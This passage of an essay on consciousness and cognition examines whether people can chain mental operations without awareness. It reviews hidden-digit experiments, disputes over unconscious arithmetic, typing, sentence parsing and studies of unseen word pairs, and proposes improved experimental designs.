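The missing ignition is hard to attribute to a lack of sensitivity. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and that other areas responded when the pictures disappeared. It adds that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

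These failures count against one account of where and when broadcasting happens in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise that account and keep the computational idea of a workspace. Almost none of the evidence bears on what people can do with conscious information, because participants did nothing with most of the pictures. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for testing both theories in monkeys and mice.

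### Rosenthal's scepticism

Rosenthal accepts that thinking is useful, but asks what a thought gains by being conscious, since people also have unconscious thoughts. He leaves perception aside and concludes that thoughts, desires and intentions gain no significant benefit from being conscious.

His main argument is that one thought leads to another because of what the thoughts are about, and they have that content whether or not they are conscious. For example, the thought that it is raining, together with a desire to stay dry, tends to make a person take an umbrella. If content explains why a chain of thoughts makes sense, consciousness has little left to explain. He makes a similar argument about control. The effects that conflicting desires have on each other can determine which one wins, without a separate process to oversee them.

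As evidence, Rosenthal cites experiments by Benjamin Libet and Patrick Haggard in which brain activity that initiated a simple movement came before people's conscious decision to make it. He suggests that thoughts in general may also have their effects first and become conscious afterwards, though he describes this extension as speculation that would be hard to test. He also cites work by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who found that conscious deliberation led to better simple purchases but worse complex ones. Neither finding is about long chains of reasoning, since moving a finger takes one step and choosing between complicated products may depend mostly on weighing many features together.

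The argument from content also assumes that thoughts can affect each other. A belief about rain can lead someone to take an umbrella only if it affects the processes that plan what to take. On the workspace theory, unconscious contents often lack such connections, so two thoughts whose contents fit together could still never interact. Rosenthal replies, in the case of perception, that flexible thinking may bring consciousness with it. He holds that a state is conscious when a person has a further thought that she is in that state. Thinking flexibly about a perception will probably produce such a thought, but on his account the benefit may come from the flexible thinking alone.

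Rosenthal thinks that conscious states do have effects, but that these are too small or too varied to bring a consistent benefit. T. H. Huxley went further, comparing consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine, in a passage that Seth (2008) quotes in *Functions of Consciousness*.

### Global availability without awareness

Rosenthal and the workspace theorists agree that flexible use of information is valuable, but disagree about whether consciousness consists of it. Dehaene and Naccache identify consciousness with global availability, so in their view consciousness does whatever availability does. Rosenthal holds that a thought could be available to every process in a system without being conscious, if the system had no thought about having it.

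Broadcasting alone is not enough for awareness or global availability. If 20 programs read from one shared file, each receives whatever the others write, but few people would call the system aware. The contents aren't globally available either, because each program can use them only in the ways its programmers foresaw. A better test would be a system in which many processes could use a result for tasks that were new to them. Claude, as studied by Gurnee and colleagues, is a candidate, but it can't show that availability occurs without awareness unless somebody first establishes that the model is unaware.

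The clearest evidence that people can freely use information they cannot report would be someone doing so in a new, unprepared task. The experiments described here provide no convincing example. Blindsight patients respond when someone makes them guess, masked digits trigger prepared responses, and unseen stop signals slow a movement that people already knew they might have to stop. As far as these experiments show, people can report any information they can use freely.

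This supports the access view if "awareness" means conscious access. It provides no evidence that subjective experience contributes anything further, because the experiments never vary experience while keeping access the same. A defender of the serial-depth view could therefore accept that flexible routing matters and still deny that experience does. But if she accepts that routing matters, she can attribute the whole gain from deliberation to extra steps only if the results of those steps can reach the right process without conscious access. Experiments are needed to determine whether people can do this even for two operations on a digit they have not seen.

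## Chaining two operations on stimuli that are not seen

The most direct way to test whether chaining needs awareness is to hide a digit from people and have them do two operations on it, the second using the result of the first. If they can do either operation alone but not the two in a row, awareness may contribute something to the chain. The psychologists Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene ran this experiment, and people failed to chain the operations. That result is among the best evidence for the access view, but the hidden digits may have been too faint for their effect to last through two steps.

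### Hiding a stimulus and checking that people missed it

Kouider and Dehaene (2007), in *Levels of processing during non-conscious perception*, consider it well established that masked stimuli can trigger many kinds of processing. But masking works only with very brief displays, which leaves little time to do a sum.

Continuous flash suppression hides stimuli for longer, sometimes for several seconds. The experimenter shows the stimulus to one eye and a patchwork of coloured shapes, which changes about ten times a second, to the other. People see only the patchwork. Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, used this method to hide sums for up to two seconds, and argued that this gives unconscious processes ample time to work. Moors and Hesselmann (2017), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, know of no evidence that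 the extra time helps, and point out that long suppression may weaken the signal in the brain especially strongly.

Experimenters check for awareness either by asking people to rate what they saw or by making them choose between alternatives and seeing whether they do better than chance. When rating what she saw, a cautious person may say she saw nothing even though she caught a glimpse. In a forced choice, an unconscious influence on her guesses can look like awareness.

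A forced-choice test can also be too hard to detect partial awareness. In a 2012 experiment on hidden pairs of digits, François Ric and Dominique Muller had participants guess which of 25 possible pairs had appeared. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, point out that someone who had seen only one digit would still usually guess wrong. When they repeated the experiment, they asked participants to choose between the real pair and one that shared no digit with it, so seeing one digit was enough to answer correctly.

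### Add two, then compare with five

In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), Sackur and Dehaene asked participants to add two to a digit or subtract two from it, then decide whether the result was larger or smaller than five. They studied this chain in four experiments. One measured response times, another used a signal to control when people answered, a third used priming (in which one stimulus affects the response to the next), and the last used hidden digits.

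*L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, a set of slides by Dehaene (2009), describes the experiment with hidden digits. The digits were 2, 4, 6 and 8, and participants did one of four tasks. They named the digit, added or subtracted two, compared the digit with five, or did the arithmetic and then the comparison. They had to answer even if they had seen nothing. They did better than chance on each of the three single tasks but were at chance on the combined one. When they could see the digits, they could do the combined task too.

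Only some digits show whether a person has used the result of the addition. If she has to add two to 4, the correct answer is "larger", because the result is 6, but comparing the 4 itself with five gives "smaller". If she has to add two to 6, she can answer "larger" correctly by comparing the 6 itself with five.

In the experiments with visible digits, the comparison seemed to start before the addition had finished, and at first it used the digit on the screen instead of the sum. With 4 + 2, the comparison therefore begins by favouring the wrong answer. Even when people are aware of everything they need, they run the two steps partly in parallel instead of in series.

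Passing a result from one operation to the next also takes time. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people do two quick tasks in a row, with the second either dependent on the first or independent of it. Chaining made response times longer and more variable than doing two tasks in a row usually does. This is a problem for a simple serial-depth view, on which deliberation only runs fast operations in sequence. Something has to hold back the second operation until its input is ready, and then direct it to the right input.

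Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining depends on conscious control, and *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information* (2025) cites this conclusion as a reason for giving neural networks a workspace. But the result fits poorly with an idea that Finkbeiner and Friedman attribute to Dehaene and his colleagues, that a consciously prepared chain of processes can run on unseen digits. Participants in the combined task had also prepared a chain, and it did not run. Either conscious preparation cannot link two operations, or the link was ready but the signal from the unseen digit was too weak to pass through it.

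### How a weak signal could break the chain

A small calculation shows how badly noise can damage a chain. Suppose each of two steps has two possible outcomes and is right with probability p, and that errors in one step are independent of errors in the other. The final answer is right if both steps are right, and also if both are wrong, because the second error cancels the first. So

P(chain right) = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

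If each step is right 56 per cent of the time, the chain is right 50.72 per cent of the time (0.3136 + 0.1936 = 0.5072). The advantage over guessing shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.72. The number of trials needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so the chain needs roughly 70 times as many. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent level, a single step needs about 550 trials and the chain about 38,000. An experiment of ordinary size would find people at chance on the chain even if they were chaining on every trial.

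The calculation assumes that each step adds new noise. Suppose instead that the hidden digit gets through perfectly on 12 per cent of trials and not at all on the rest, when people guess. They would still be right 56 per cent of the time on a single step. If they could link the steps, they would also be right 56 per cent of the time on the chain, because both steps would work whenever the digit got through. Chance performance on the chain would then be good evidence that they could not link the steps. The strength of the null result as evidence therefore depends on where the errors come from.

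de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues (2011), in *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, suggest a different way for a weak signal to fail. On their account, the brain accumulates evidence about a stimulus until the total reaches a threshold, which completes the decision. Someone forced to answer before then can still use the partial total, and will do somewhat better than chance. A second operation, however, has to wait for the first to reach its threshold. A hidden digit may never supply enough evidence for that, even if the pathway from one operation to the next is the same for seen and unseen digits. Dehaene is an author of this paper as well, so the alternative explanation comes partly from one of the people who ran the original experiment.

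The idea came from an experiment in which participants looked at five arrows in quick succession and decided whether most pointed left or right. The arrows and their timing were always the same, but one kind of mask made them hard to see and another left them fairly visible. When asked how many arrows had pointed in a given direction, a question with six possible answers, participants were right 31 per cent of the time with the stronger mask and 73 per cent with the weaker one.

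De Lange and colleagues then measured how strongly a single arrow affected a quick response to the next stimulus. An arrow pointing the same way sped up responses by 55 milliseconds when it was hard to see and by 50 milliseconds when it was visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. The initial signals from the two kinds of arrow therefore seemed equally strong.

But participants chose the right direction 60 per cent of the time with the poorly visible arrows and 81 per cent with the visible ones. When the arrows were visible, people gave less weight to the last one if the earlier ones had mostly agreed. When they could hardly see the arrows, they added each one to the total regardless of whether the earlier ones had agreed.

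This experiment makes the weak-signal explanation plausible, but it does not measure how much evidence Sackur and Dehaene's hidden digits supplied. The explanation is also partly compatible with the access view. De Lange and colleagues suggest that full awareness may be necessary for the evidence to reach the threshold. If so, awareness contributes to chaining by turning a faint tendency towards 6 into a definite 6 that the next operation can use. A defender of the serial-depth view has to claim that a strong enough signal could reach the threshold without awareness, and nobody has tested that with two chained operations.

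### The dispute over unseen sums

Sklar and colleagues claimed to have shown that people can solve problems such as 9 − 3 − 4 without seeing them, which would require chaining two subtractions unconsciously. They hid the problems with continuous flash suppression, then showed a visible number and asked participants to say it aloud. If participants said "two" faster than they said other numbers after 9 − 3 − 4, they had presumably worked out the answer.

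For subtraction, participants were faster when the number matched the answer, whether the sum had been hidden for 1.7 or 2 seconds. Sklar and colleagues estimated the gain at about 15 milliseconds for someone who scored exactly at chance on the awareness test. The effect also appeared for subtraction in a second experiment with shorter displays. It did not appear for addition in either experiment, although people find addition easier. Sklar and colleagues suggested that the answers to the additions had come too early and faded. They obtained an effect for addition when they changed the task and used only two digits, as in 8 + 7. Participants made errors on 3.2 per cent of trials when a visible sum had the same answer as the hidden one, and on 4.4 per cent when it did not. But adding two digits takes only one operation, so this result is not evidence of chaining.

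Moors and Hesselmann obtained the original data and reproduced the published statistics. They then used a model that allows for some target numbers being slower to say than others, whatever comes before them. The advantage for subtraction remained, but the evidence for it was weak. When they analysed subtraction and addition together, the model that best predicted the data included no effect of the hidden sums.

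Moors and Hesselmann next object that response times did not vary with a number's distance from the answer. People usually respond faster to 7 than to 9 after a hidden 6, because a number has less effect on a later one the further apart the two are in value. If participants had worked out that 9 − 3 − 4 is 2, they should have responded faster to 3 than to 5. The lack of this pattern is stronger evidence against the claim than their final point, that the response time on a given trial does not reveal whether the number matched the answer, because an effect of 15 milliseconds would be hard to detect on single trials even if it were real.

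Andrew Karpinski and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with 94 people, using sums hidden for 1.3 seconds. They first reported an effect for addition but not subtraction, the reverse of the original finding. They then discovered an error in the template that had condensed the raw data. After correcting it, they found no evidence of unconscious arithmetic, according to the retraction notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously* (2017). A revised paper in 2018, which also describes 94 participants, reported a weak effect for subtraction.

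FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2018 paper as a successful replication. That is generous, because the presence and direction of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data. The atlas lists no other replication, although Dogge, Gayet and Peelen (2022) preregistered one in *Doing arithmetic non-consciously*.

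### Selecting unaware participants afterwards

Sklar and colleagues excluded anyone who did better than chance on the awareness test or who reported seeing the sums, which removed more than half of the people tested. The psychologist David Shanks has pointed out that excluding people this way can create the appearance of unconscious processing.

But the test is noisy. Suppose everyone in a group sees just enough to be right 55 per cent of the time, and each person does 100 trials. The experimenter excludes anyone with 59 or more correct, the lowest score significantly better than chance. About three-quarters of the group will pass as unaware, with an average score of about 53 per cent. If the experimenter tested them again, their average would go back up to 55, because the low scores that kept them in were partly bad luck (regression to the mean). Any effect of the hidden stimulus on their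 behaviour could come from the little they saw.

In Sklar and colleagues' second experiment, the participants they kept still scored above chance as a group on the awareness test. The researchers replied that awareness was unlikely to have caused the effect of the hidden sums, because people who scored higher on this test showed a smaller effect. They also estimated the effect for someone scoring exactly at chance and still found one. But they treated the score as an accurate measure of what the person saw. Random error in the score flattens the line relating it to the effect, which can produce a spurious effect at the score that represents no awareness.

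Tal and Mudrik's work is easier to interpret, because selection can't explain the absence of an effect. They repeated an experiment in which Ric and Muller had hidden an instruction as well as the digits. The word "add" appeared for 30 milliseconds, then two digits for 20 milliseconds, with masks before and after each. After another 1.2 seconds a visible character appeared, and participants decided whether it was a number or a letter. Ric and Muller had found that a hidden "2" and "3" made people faster at recognising a 5 as a number, but only after the hidden instruction to add. If that were right, people could unconsciously chain two steps, using an instruction to choose an operation and then carrying it out, and could hold the result for a second.

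Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people and analysed data from 126, after excluding those who had shown signs of awareness, made many errors or had too few usable trials. The hidden instruction made no difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The result was the same when they excluded only the people who had done better than chance on the awareness tests, which left 195. Rating visibility on every trial might have distracted participants from the main task, so they ran a second experiment without the ratings, closer to the original. They again found no effect. There is now little reason to believe that people can follow an unseen instruction to add, though a hidden instruction is a harder test than a visible instruction applied to a hidden digit.

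### Relations between unseen numbers

Some evidence for a more modest kind of unconscious combination has held up better. In his course *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient*, Dehaene (2026) describes an experiment he published in 2011 with Filip Van Opstal and Floris de Lange. Participants judged whether the sum of four visible digits was larger or smaller than 20. Four hidden digits shown just before also influenced the judgement, although participants could not identify them.

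The brain may not need to chain two operations, addition and then comparison, to judge whether several digits total more than 20. If each large digit pushes the decision a little towards "larger" and each small digit pushes it towards "smaller", the pushes can add up in parallel and no process has to compute a total. Dehaene himself describes the result as approximate arithmetic.

Another experiment comes closer to requiring two steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*, showed participants two visible numbers and asked whether they were on the same side of five, like 7 and 9, or on different sides, like 1 and 6. Two masked numbers appeared for 32 milliseconds before the visible pair. To register whether the masked numbers were on the same side, the brain would have to compare each with five and then compare the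 two results. Neither number alone determines the answer, so the separate effects of each number would not be enough.

The relation between the hidden numbers affected responses, but people did worse when the hidden and visible pairs had the same relation, the reverse of the usual effect. The researchers had expected this reversal from earlier work with words and faces, and they attribute it to attention. If the effect is real, it shows that the brain registered the relation, whatever the effect's direction. However, the analysis of the first experiment included only 21 people, and the awareness test had only 64 trials and used pairs of identical numbers. People who saw a little could easily have passed as unaware on such a short test.

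The participants in this experiment also practised the same judgement on visible numbers hundreds of times, which may matter a great deal. In *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, Faivre and colleagues (2014) presented a spoken and a written digit outside participants' awareness and found that whether the two matched influenced a later judgement about letters. The effect appeared only when participants had consciously practised the task beforehand. So people may be able to apply a combination to unseen stimuli once they have learned it, as they can carry out other practised sequences with little awareness. That is a weaker ability than chaining two operations in a new way, which deliberation requires.

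### Holding and changing an unseen item

A chain must also store each intermediate result until the next step uses it. Most effects of masked stimuli fade within a second, and Dehaene's 2009 slides quote a joke by his colleague Lionel Naccache that the unconscious "is structured like a decaying exponential". But in the arrow experiment, people added up evidence from poorly visible arrows for more than a second, and other experiments have found traces that last several seconds.

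In 2011 David Soto and two colleagues briefly showed people a tilted pattern of stripes and masked it. After a delay, participants judged whether a second pattern was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. They did better than chance even on trials where they reported no experience of the first pattern. Darinka Trübutschek, working with Dehaene and others, later found that people could point to where an unseen square had appeared, even after several seconds, more often than guessing would allow. Her group proposed that the memory was a temporary change in the connections between neurons, which can outlast the activity that produced it.

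Holding an item in memory is easier than operating on it. In 2019 Trübutschek and her colleagues asked participants to mentally rotate the square's position around the screen and report the resulting location. Participants again did better than chance when they had not seen the square. Their brain activity during the rotation resembled that seen during conscious effort, and contained information about the location they would go on to report. The researchers suggest that participants consciously rotated a guess influenced by the unseen square, rather than operating on unconscious content. If so, what lasted without awareness was a passive trace, which is not enough for a chain of operations unless some process can read it and act on it.

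People could have used the same trick in Sackur and Dehaene's combined task. Someone who named the hidden digits better than chance could have guessed "4", consciously added two and answered "larger". Her answers would have been better than chance, though perhaps only slightly. The group stayed at chance, which suggests that participants did not do this, or that their guesses were right too rarely for it to show. Because the trick is possible, good performance on such a task would not prove unconscious chaining unless the experimenters could rule out that participants were consciously working from a guess.

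### An experiment with matched signals

Even allowing for weak signals and selection, it is reasonably clear that people can do a single familiar operation on a digit they report not seeing. No experiment has convincingly shown that they can pass the result to a second operation in a task they have not practised. This is only weak evidence that they cannot, because no study has used an unseen digit whose signal was demonstrably strong enough. Dehaene is similarly cautious in his 2026 lecture, where he lists chains of operations among the things that consciousness might make possible.

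A better test would compare seen and unseen digits that people use equally well in a single operation. Experimenters could mask one set so that participants reported seeing nothing, and show the other set for longer but blurred, so that participants plainly saw a digit but often mistook it for another. They would adjust the mask and the blur for each participant until they got each single operation right about 65 per cent of the time in both conditions. People can reach about this accuracy with unseen stimuli. In a 1986 experiment by Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle, people who thought they were right less than 55 per cent of the time were right on 64.8 per cent of trials.

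Everyone would then do the combined task on both kinds of digit. When the instruction was to add two, the digits would be 2 and 4, so anyone who skipped the addition and compared the digit itself with five would always answer "smaller" and be right only half the time. A visible cue would indicate the operation, which would change from trial to trial so that people could not simply learn to answer "larger" to a 4. A strict time limit would make it harder to guess a digit and reason from the guess. To avoid regression to the mean, the experimenters would select unaware participants using one set of trials and measure their awareness again using another.

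If only signal strength matters, people should do equally well on the chain in both conditions, and they should be right about 65 per cent of the time if their only errors come from misreading the digit. If passing on the result requires awareness, accuracy should stay near 65 per cent in the seen condition and fall to 50 per cent in the unseen condition, a difference that a few hundred trials would reveal. The difference is hardest to detect when fresh noise enters at both steps. The formula above then gives 54.5 per cent, and telling that from 50 per cent would take about 2,000 trials in each condition.

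Even this design would match only the signal that first reaches each operation. In the arrow experiment, visible and poorly visible arrows had equal effects on a quick response, but brain activity over the visual areas diverged about 145 milliseconds after each arrow appeared. If this later activity makes a stimulus conscious, as the workspace theory holds, experimenters cannot match it between a digit that people see and one that they do not.

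## Multistep processing in skills, language and learning without awareness

The signal from a hidden digit may be too weak to last through two operations, so we also need cases where the input is strong but people don't notice the steps. A typist sees the word she is copying, and a listener hears every word of a sentence, but neither could describe most of the processing that follows. If each step in that processing uses the result of the one before, people can carry out a series of operations without being aware of each one.

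Steps that follow each other in time do not always form a chain, in which each step uses the result of the one before. One sign of a chain is that mistakes carry over. Suppose someone has to add 17 to 4, double the result and then add 7. If she thinks the first sum is 22, she will end up with 51 instead of 49. But if she dials one wrong digit of a phone number, the digits she has to dial after it don't change.

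### Typing and music

Logan and Crump proposed that skilled typing has two levels, an outer loop that selects words and an inner loop that produces the keystrokes for each word. *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure* reviews evidence that the inner loop is automatic. Skilled typists have little explicit knowledge of where the keys are, and they type words faster than non-words.

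An old theory held that such sequences are associative chains, in which feedback from each movement triggers the next. According to *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning*, the psychologist Karl Lashley objected that people can combine movements freely and make errors that a simple chain would not produce. For example, typists often swap neighbouring letters, as in "teh", which suggests that both letters were ready at once.

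Kornysheva, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Competitive Queuing of Ordinal Structure Underlies Skilled Sequential Action*, tested whether each movement in a learned sequence triggers the next. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 16 people who had spent two days learning sequences of five finger presses, and trained a program to recognise the pattern just before each press. They then looked for the same patterns in the last second before the signal to start. The patterns for several presses were present together, whereas only the first should have been present if each press triggered the next. The earlier a press came in the sequence, the stronger its pattern, except that the fourth and fifth did not differ reliably. Muscle recordings showed preparation only for the first press.

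Kornysheva and colleagues favour a theory in which the planned presses compete. The strongest happens first and then switches off, which lets the next strongest through. The third press depends on the second only for its timing, because the brain had already planned which finger would come third.

In another theory of typing, each keystroke depends more directly on earlier ones. The intention to type "dog" and a record of the keys struck so far together cue the memory of the next key. But the record only keeps the typist's place in a word she has already chosen.

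Each movement may involve a short chain of steps. *C-SMB 2.0*, a review of research on movement sequences, describes a model in which the system searches for the stored program for a response and then unpacks it into detailed commands. These two steps form a chain because unpacking needs the result of the search, and they are the same every time.

Similarly, a pianist who misses the E in a memorised scale still plays F next. Ariani, Kordjazi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences* that in a long, fast sequence, people have to plan later movements while making the current one. A jazz pianist who builds a phrase around a wrong note does use the result of an earlier step, but she has heard that note.

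### Sentences

Parsing, or working out how the words of a sentence fit together, is a better example of a chain. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", a reader must recognise "that chased the cats" as a description of the dog before she can connect "was tired" with "the dog" rather than the nearer "the cats". A mistake at one step also carries over to the next. Many people reading "The old man the boats" first take "the old man" as a phrase, and the rest makes no sense until they go back and read "man" as a verb.

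Readers are usually unaware of these operations, and most sentences are new to them, so they cannot simply be remembering what each sentence means. But they are aware of the words and of much of the meaning as it builds up. Someone who stops after "chased the cats" can say that a dog chased some cats. Parsing is therefore good evidence that people can chain operations they are unaware of, but weaker evidence that they can do so without conscious access to the intermediate results. Some of those results may never become accessible, but this is hard to establish because asking about a result draws attention to it.

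The chains people manage this way also seem to be short. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" has just one relative clause inside another, but most people have to work it out deliberately.

Hidden phrases would provide a stricter test. In the paper that reported their work on sums, Sklar and colleagues also claimed that people can process the meaning of phrases without seeing them. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) lists this paper among claims of unconscious integration, many of which other researchers have challenged or failed to replicate.

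### Learning a sequence without noticing it

In a common experiment on implicit learning, a light appears in one of four positions and participants press the matching key. The positions follow a repeating order that participants aren't told about. Participants get faster, then slow down when the order changes, and some cannot say that there was a pattern. *The hippocampus and implicit memory (by any other name)* (2024) describes such learning more generally as the unconscious extraction of regularities from the environment.

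This does not require a chain of predictions, each built on the last. The brain may combine several earlier positions to make each prediction, but the participant has seen all of them. To anticipate the fifth light, for example, she may need to know where the third and fourth appeared. Even if she had expected the fourth somewhere else, she would see its actual position before the fifth appeared. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn a regularity without being able to report it, but it provides little evidence about chaining.

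### When practice replaces the calculation

Practice can make a task so easy that people no longer notice any steps. The steps may still happen without awareness, or people may have stopped calculating and started remembering, as Logan (1988) proposes in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*. In his theory, each encounter with a problem leaves a separate memory, called an instance. Performance is automatic when it relies on retrieving these memories, which happens only after practice in a consistent environment.

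Suppose someone has to say which letter comes three places after F. At first she counts G, H, I, which takes three steps. After enough practice, she recalls "I" in one step, without going through G and H.

In Logan's theory, the memories race against each other and against the calculation, and the fastest determines the answer. Suppose counting always takes 1.5 seconds, while a single memory takes 6 seconds on average to arrive and is equally likely to do so at any moment. One memory will then beat the calculation about 22 per cent of the time, but the first of ten will beat it about 92 per cent of the time. A race like this can produce the usual course of improvement, in which early practice helps a great deal and later practice less and less. If n is the number of practice trials, the average response time is roughly

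T(n) = a + b × n^(−c),

where a is the time that no amount of practice removes, b is the time that practice can save, and c determines how quickly the savings come.

Researchers can test whether practice has replaced a calculation with recall or only made it faster. If people still count through the alphabet, moving five places should take longer than moving two, and practice should help with letters they have not practised. If they remember the answers, the number of places should no longer matter, and they should be slow again with a new letter. Typists type words faster than non-words, which fits the idea that they recall learned sequences, although common letter combinations could also help. Without such a test, quick and effortless performance is poor evidence for an unconscious chain of steps.

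### The sum in the middle

Abramovich and Goldfarb (2015), in *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, looked directly for an intermediate result when people add three numbers. They first had participants add three digits, such as 4, 2 and 9, and also say whether a particular digit had been in the problem. Participants took 1,348 milliseconds to reject the intermediate sum, here 6, but only 1,125 milliseconds to reject a neighbouring number such as 7. They wrongly said the intermediate sum had been in the problem 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the neighbouring numbers. So the intermediate sum stayed active after they no longer needed it, and they sometimes confused it with a digit they had seen.

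In a second experiment, participants saw a problem such as 8 + 3 + 4 for 150 milliseconds and had to ignore it. Half a second later a number appeared, and they decided whether it was odd or even, which gave them no reason to add. They responded in 576 milliseconds on average when the number was the sum of the first two digits, here 11, and in 590 milliseconds when it was unrelated. This is modest evidence, because the difference was only 14 milliseconds and there were only 23 participants, but a similar effect for problems with two digits makes this one more plausible.

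This shows at most that people took the first step automatically. Most adults remember that 8 and 3 make 11, so a single retrieval is enough. To show a chain of steps, the experimenters would have needed evidence that participants then added the 4 to reach 15. Some trials used the total as the target number, but Abramovich and Goldfarb treated them as fillers and did not analyse them. They also accept that people may have added other pairs from the problem, such as 3 and 4. In that case the brain was retrieving several familiar sums at once, with no result passed from one to the next. Because the problems were visible, the experiment shows that people can add without intending to, but not that they can add numbers they are unaware of.

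### Linking unseen word pairs

A series of experiments from Katharina Henke's group at the University of Bern challenges the access view more, because the links are new. In *Unconscious Relational Inference Recruits the Hippocampus* (Reber, Luechinger and colleagues, 2012), the researchers showed people masked word pairs such as "winter–red" and, later, "red–computer". The overlap between the pairs affected people's response times, although they had not consciously seen either pair. The researchers concluded that people can unconsciously infer a connection between "winter" and "computer".

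In *Integrating Events Across Levels of Consciousness*, Henke, Reber and Duss (2013) hid only one of the two word pairs. Each hidden pair flashed 12 times for 17 milliseconds over six seconds. The related visible pair came before or after it, with up to 13 other pairs in between. A minute after the last pairs, participants saw the outer words together and judged whether they fitted. They said yes to 38 per cent of linked words and 36 per cent of unlinked ones. Each participant judged 48 word pairs of each kind, so the difference was about one answer per person. Participants did no better than chance on an awareness test of 96 trials. The researchers excluded only three of the 60 participants, so selecting unaware participants afterwards probably does not explain the result.

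The group later used cartoons in *Larger capacity for unconscious versus conscious episodic memory* (Schneider, Züst and colleagues, 2021). Five animals passed one after another through a hiding place, and some stayed for a while. Participants later judged which animals had been inside together, which required combining the times when different animals entered and left. They were right 74 per cent of the time when the clips were visible. The table shows the results for the heavily masked clips and the word pairs. The effect size is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across participants. The two figures for the word pairs are calculated from the published test statistics.

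| Experiment | Measure | Result | p | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henke and colleagues, 57 people | "Fits" answers, linked and unlinked words | 38 and 36 per cent | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| Henke and colleagues, 57 people | Faster response to linked words | 10 ms | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Schneider and colleagues, 117 people | Correct answers (chance is 50 per cent) | 50.2 per cent | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Schneider and colleagues, 117 people | Faster response when correct | 19 ms | 0.30 | 0.10 |
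| The 62 of them who usually decide intuitively | Faster response when correct | 60 ms | 0.006 | 0.36 |
| The 55 who usually deliberate | Faster response when correct | −29 ms | 0.33 | −0.13 |

The effects are small and do not consistently appear in the same measure. Word pairs affected response times in one experiment and only the answers in another. The cartoons affected only intuitive people's response times. Schneider and colleagues had expected intuitive people to do better, which makes the finding less arbitrary, but most of the other measures in the table show no effect.

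*Inverse forgetting in unconscious episodic memory* reports that memory for masked cartoon clips improved over ten hours that included a night's sleep, and that a second experiment replicated the improvement. Replication by other groups would be more convincing. Scott and colleagues at the University of Sussex tested whether people can learn new links between stimuli that are presented to different senses and not consciously perceived. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* describes what appears to be this study as one that "purports to show" such learning. Even if people can learn a single link this way, that does not show that they can combine two. An independent experiment would need about 90 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on Henke and colleagues' "fits" answers, and more if the published figure is too high.

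*Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* reports contrasting recent evidence from five experiments with pairs of pictures that were either related, such as a camera and a tripod, or unrelated. When people saw the pairs, whether the pictures were related affected both their responses to later pairs and their brain activity. When they did not see them, the researchers found no convincing evidence of either effect. People already knew these relations, which should make them easier to process than a new link between "winter" and "computer". Different masking could explain some of the discrepancy, since Henke and colleagues flashed each pair many more times.

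Even if the Bern results are real, they may not require a chain of two dependent steps, in which "winter" brings "red" to mind and "red" then brings "computer" to mind. Both "winter" and "computer" are visible at the test, so each could activate "red" separately, and this shared association could make them seem to fit. Retrieving both links in parallel is simpler than using the result of one retrieval to start another.

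### Fixed and new chains

Dehaene and Naccache propose that operations can run unconsciously only along existing connections. This predicts that fixed, practised chains of steps can run without awareness, but new ones cannot. Typing is weak evidence for this, because the keystrokes do not use each other's results. Practised arithmetic may be weak evidence too, if it involves only one retrieval from memory instead of a chain of steps.

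Parsing supports the proposal if "fixed" refers to the connections between operations, not to their contents. A reader may never have seen a sentence before, but she has connected subjects to verbs many times. Adding two to a digit and comparing the result with five are also familiar operations, but few people have practised passing the result of the first to the second. This would explain why people can parse a new sentence without noticing how they do it, but failed on the hidden digits. The weak signal could also explain that failure.

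The unseen word pairs are a possible counterexample, because nobody has practised connecting "winter" with "computer". A clearer one would be second-order conditioning, in which someone learns that a tone predicts a puff of air, then that a light predicts the tone, and so blinks at the light. According to *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of a 2019 book, no experiment had shown this with unseen stimuli that were new to the participants and had several parts.

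A defender of the serial-depth view can reply that the difference between fixed and new chains may have nothing to do with awareness, because new chains also put more load on working memory. *Typing expertise in a large student population* describes an account on which novice typists rely on working memory from planning a word to striking the keys, while experts strike the keys automatically. A beginner is doing something new, has more to remember and is aware of more steps. Practice changes all three together, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them mattered. The sentence about the rat has a similar problem. Readers have to keep two unfinished clauses in mind, but such sentences are also rare, so readers have had less practice with them.

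Experimenters could separate these factors by training people for weeks to add two to visible digits and compare the result with five. They would then test participants on hidden digits left out of the training, so that participants could not rely on remembered answers. Success would show that people can pass a new result from one practised step to the next without being aware of the digit. The experimenters could then repeat the test while participants remembered a list of letters, which would increase the load on working memory while keeping the sequence of steps familiar. If participants then did worse on the combined task but not on either operation alone, working memory would be a better explanation than novelty.

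## Consciousness as a serial machine running on parallel hardware

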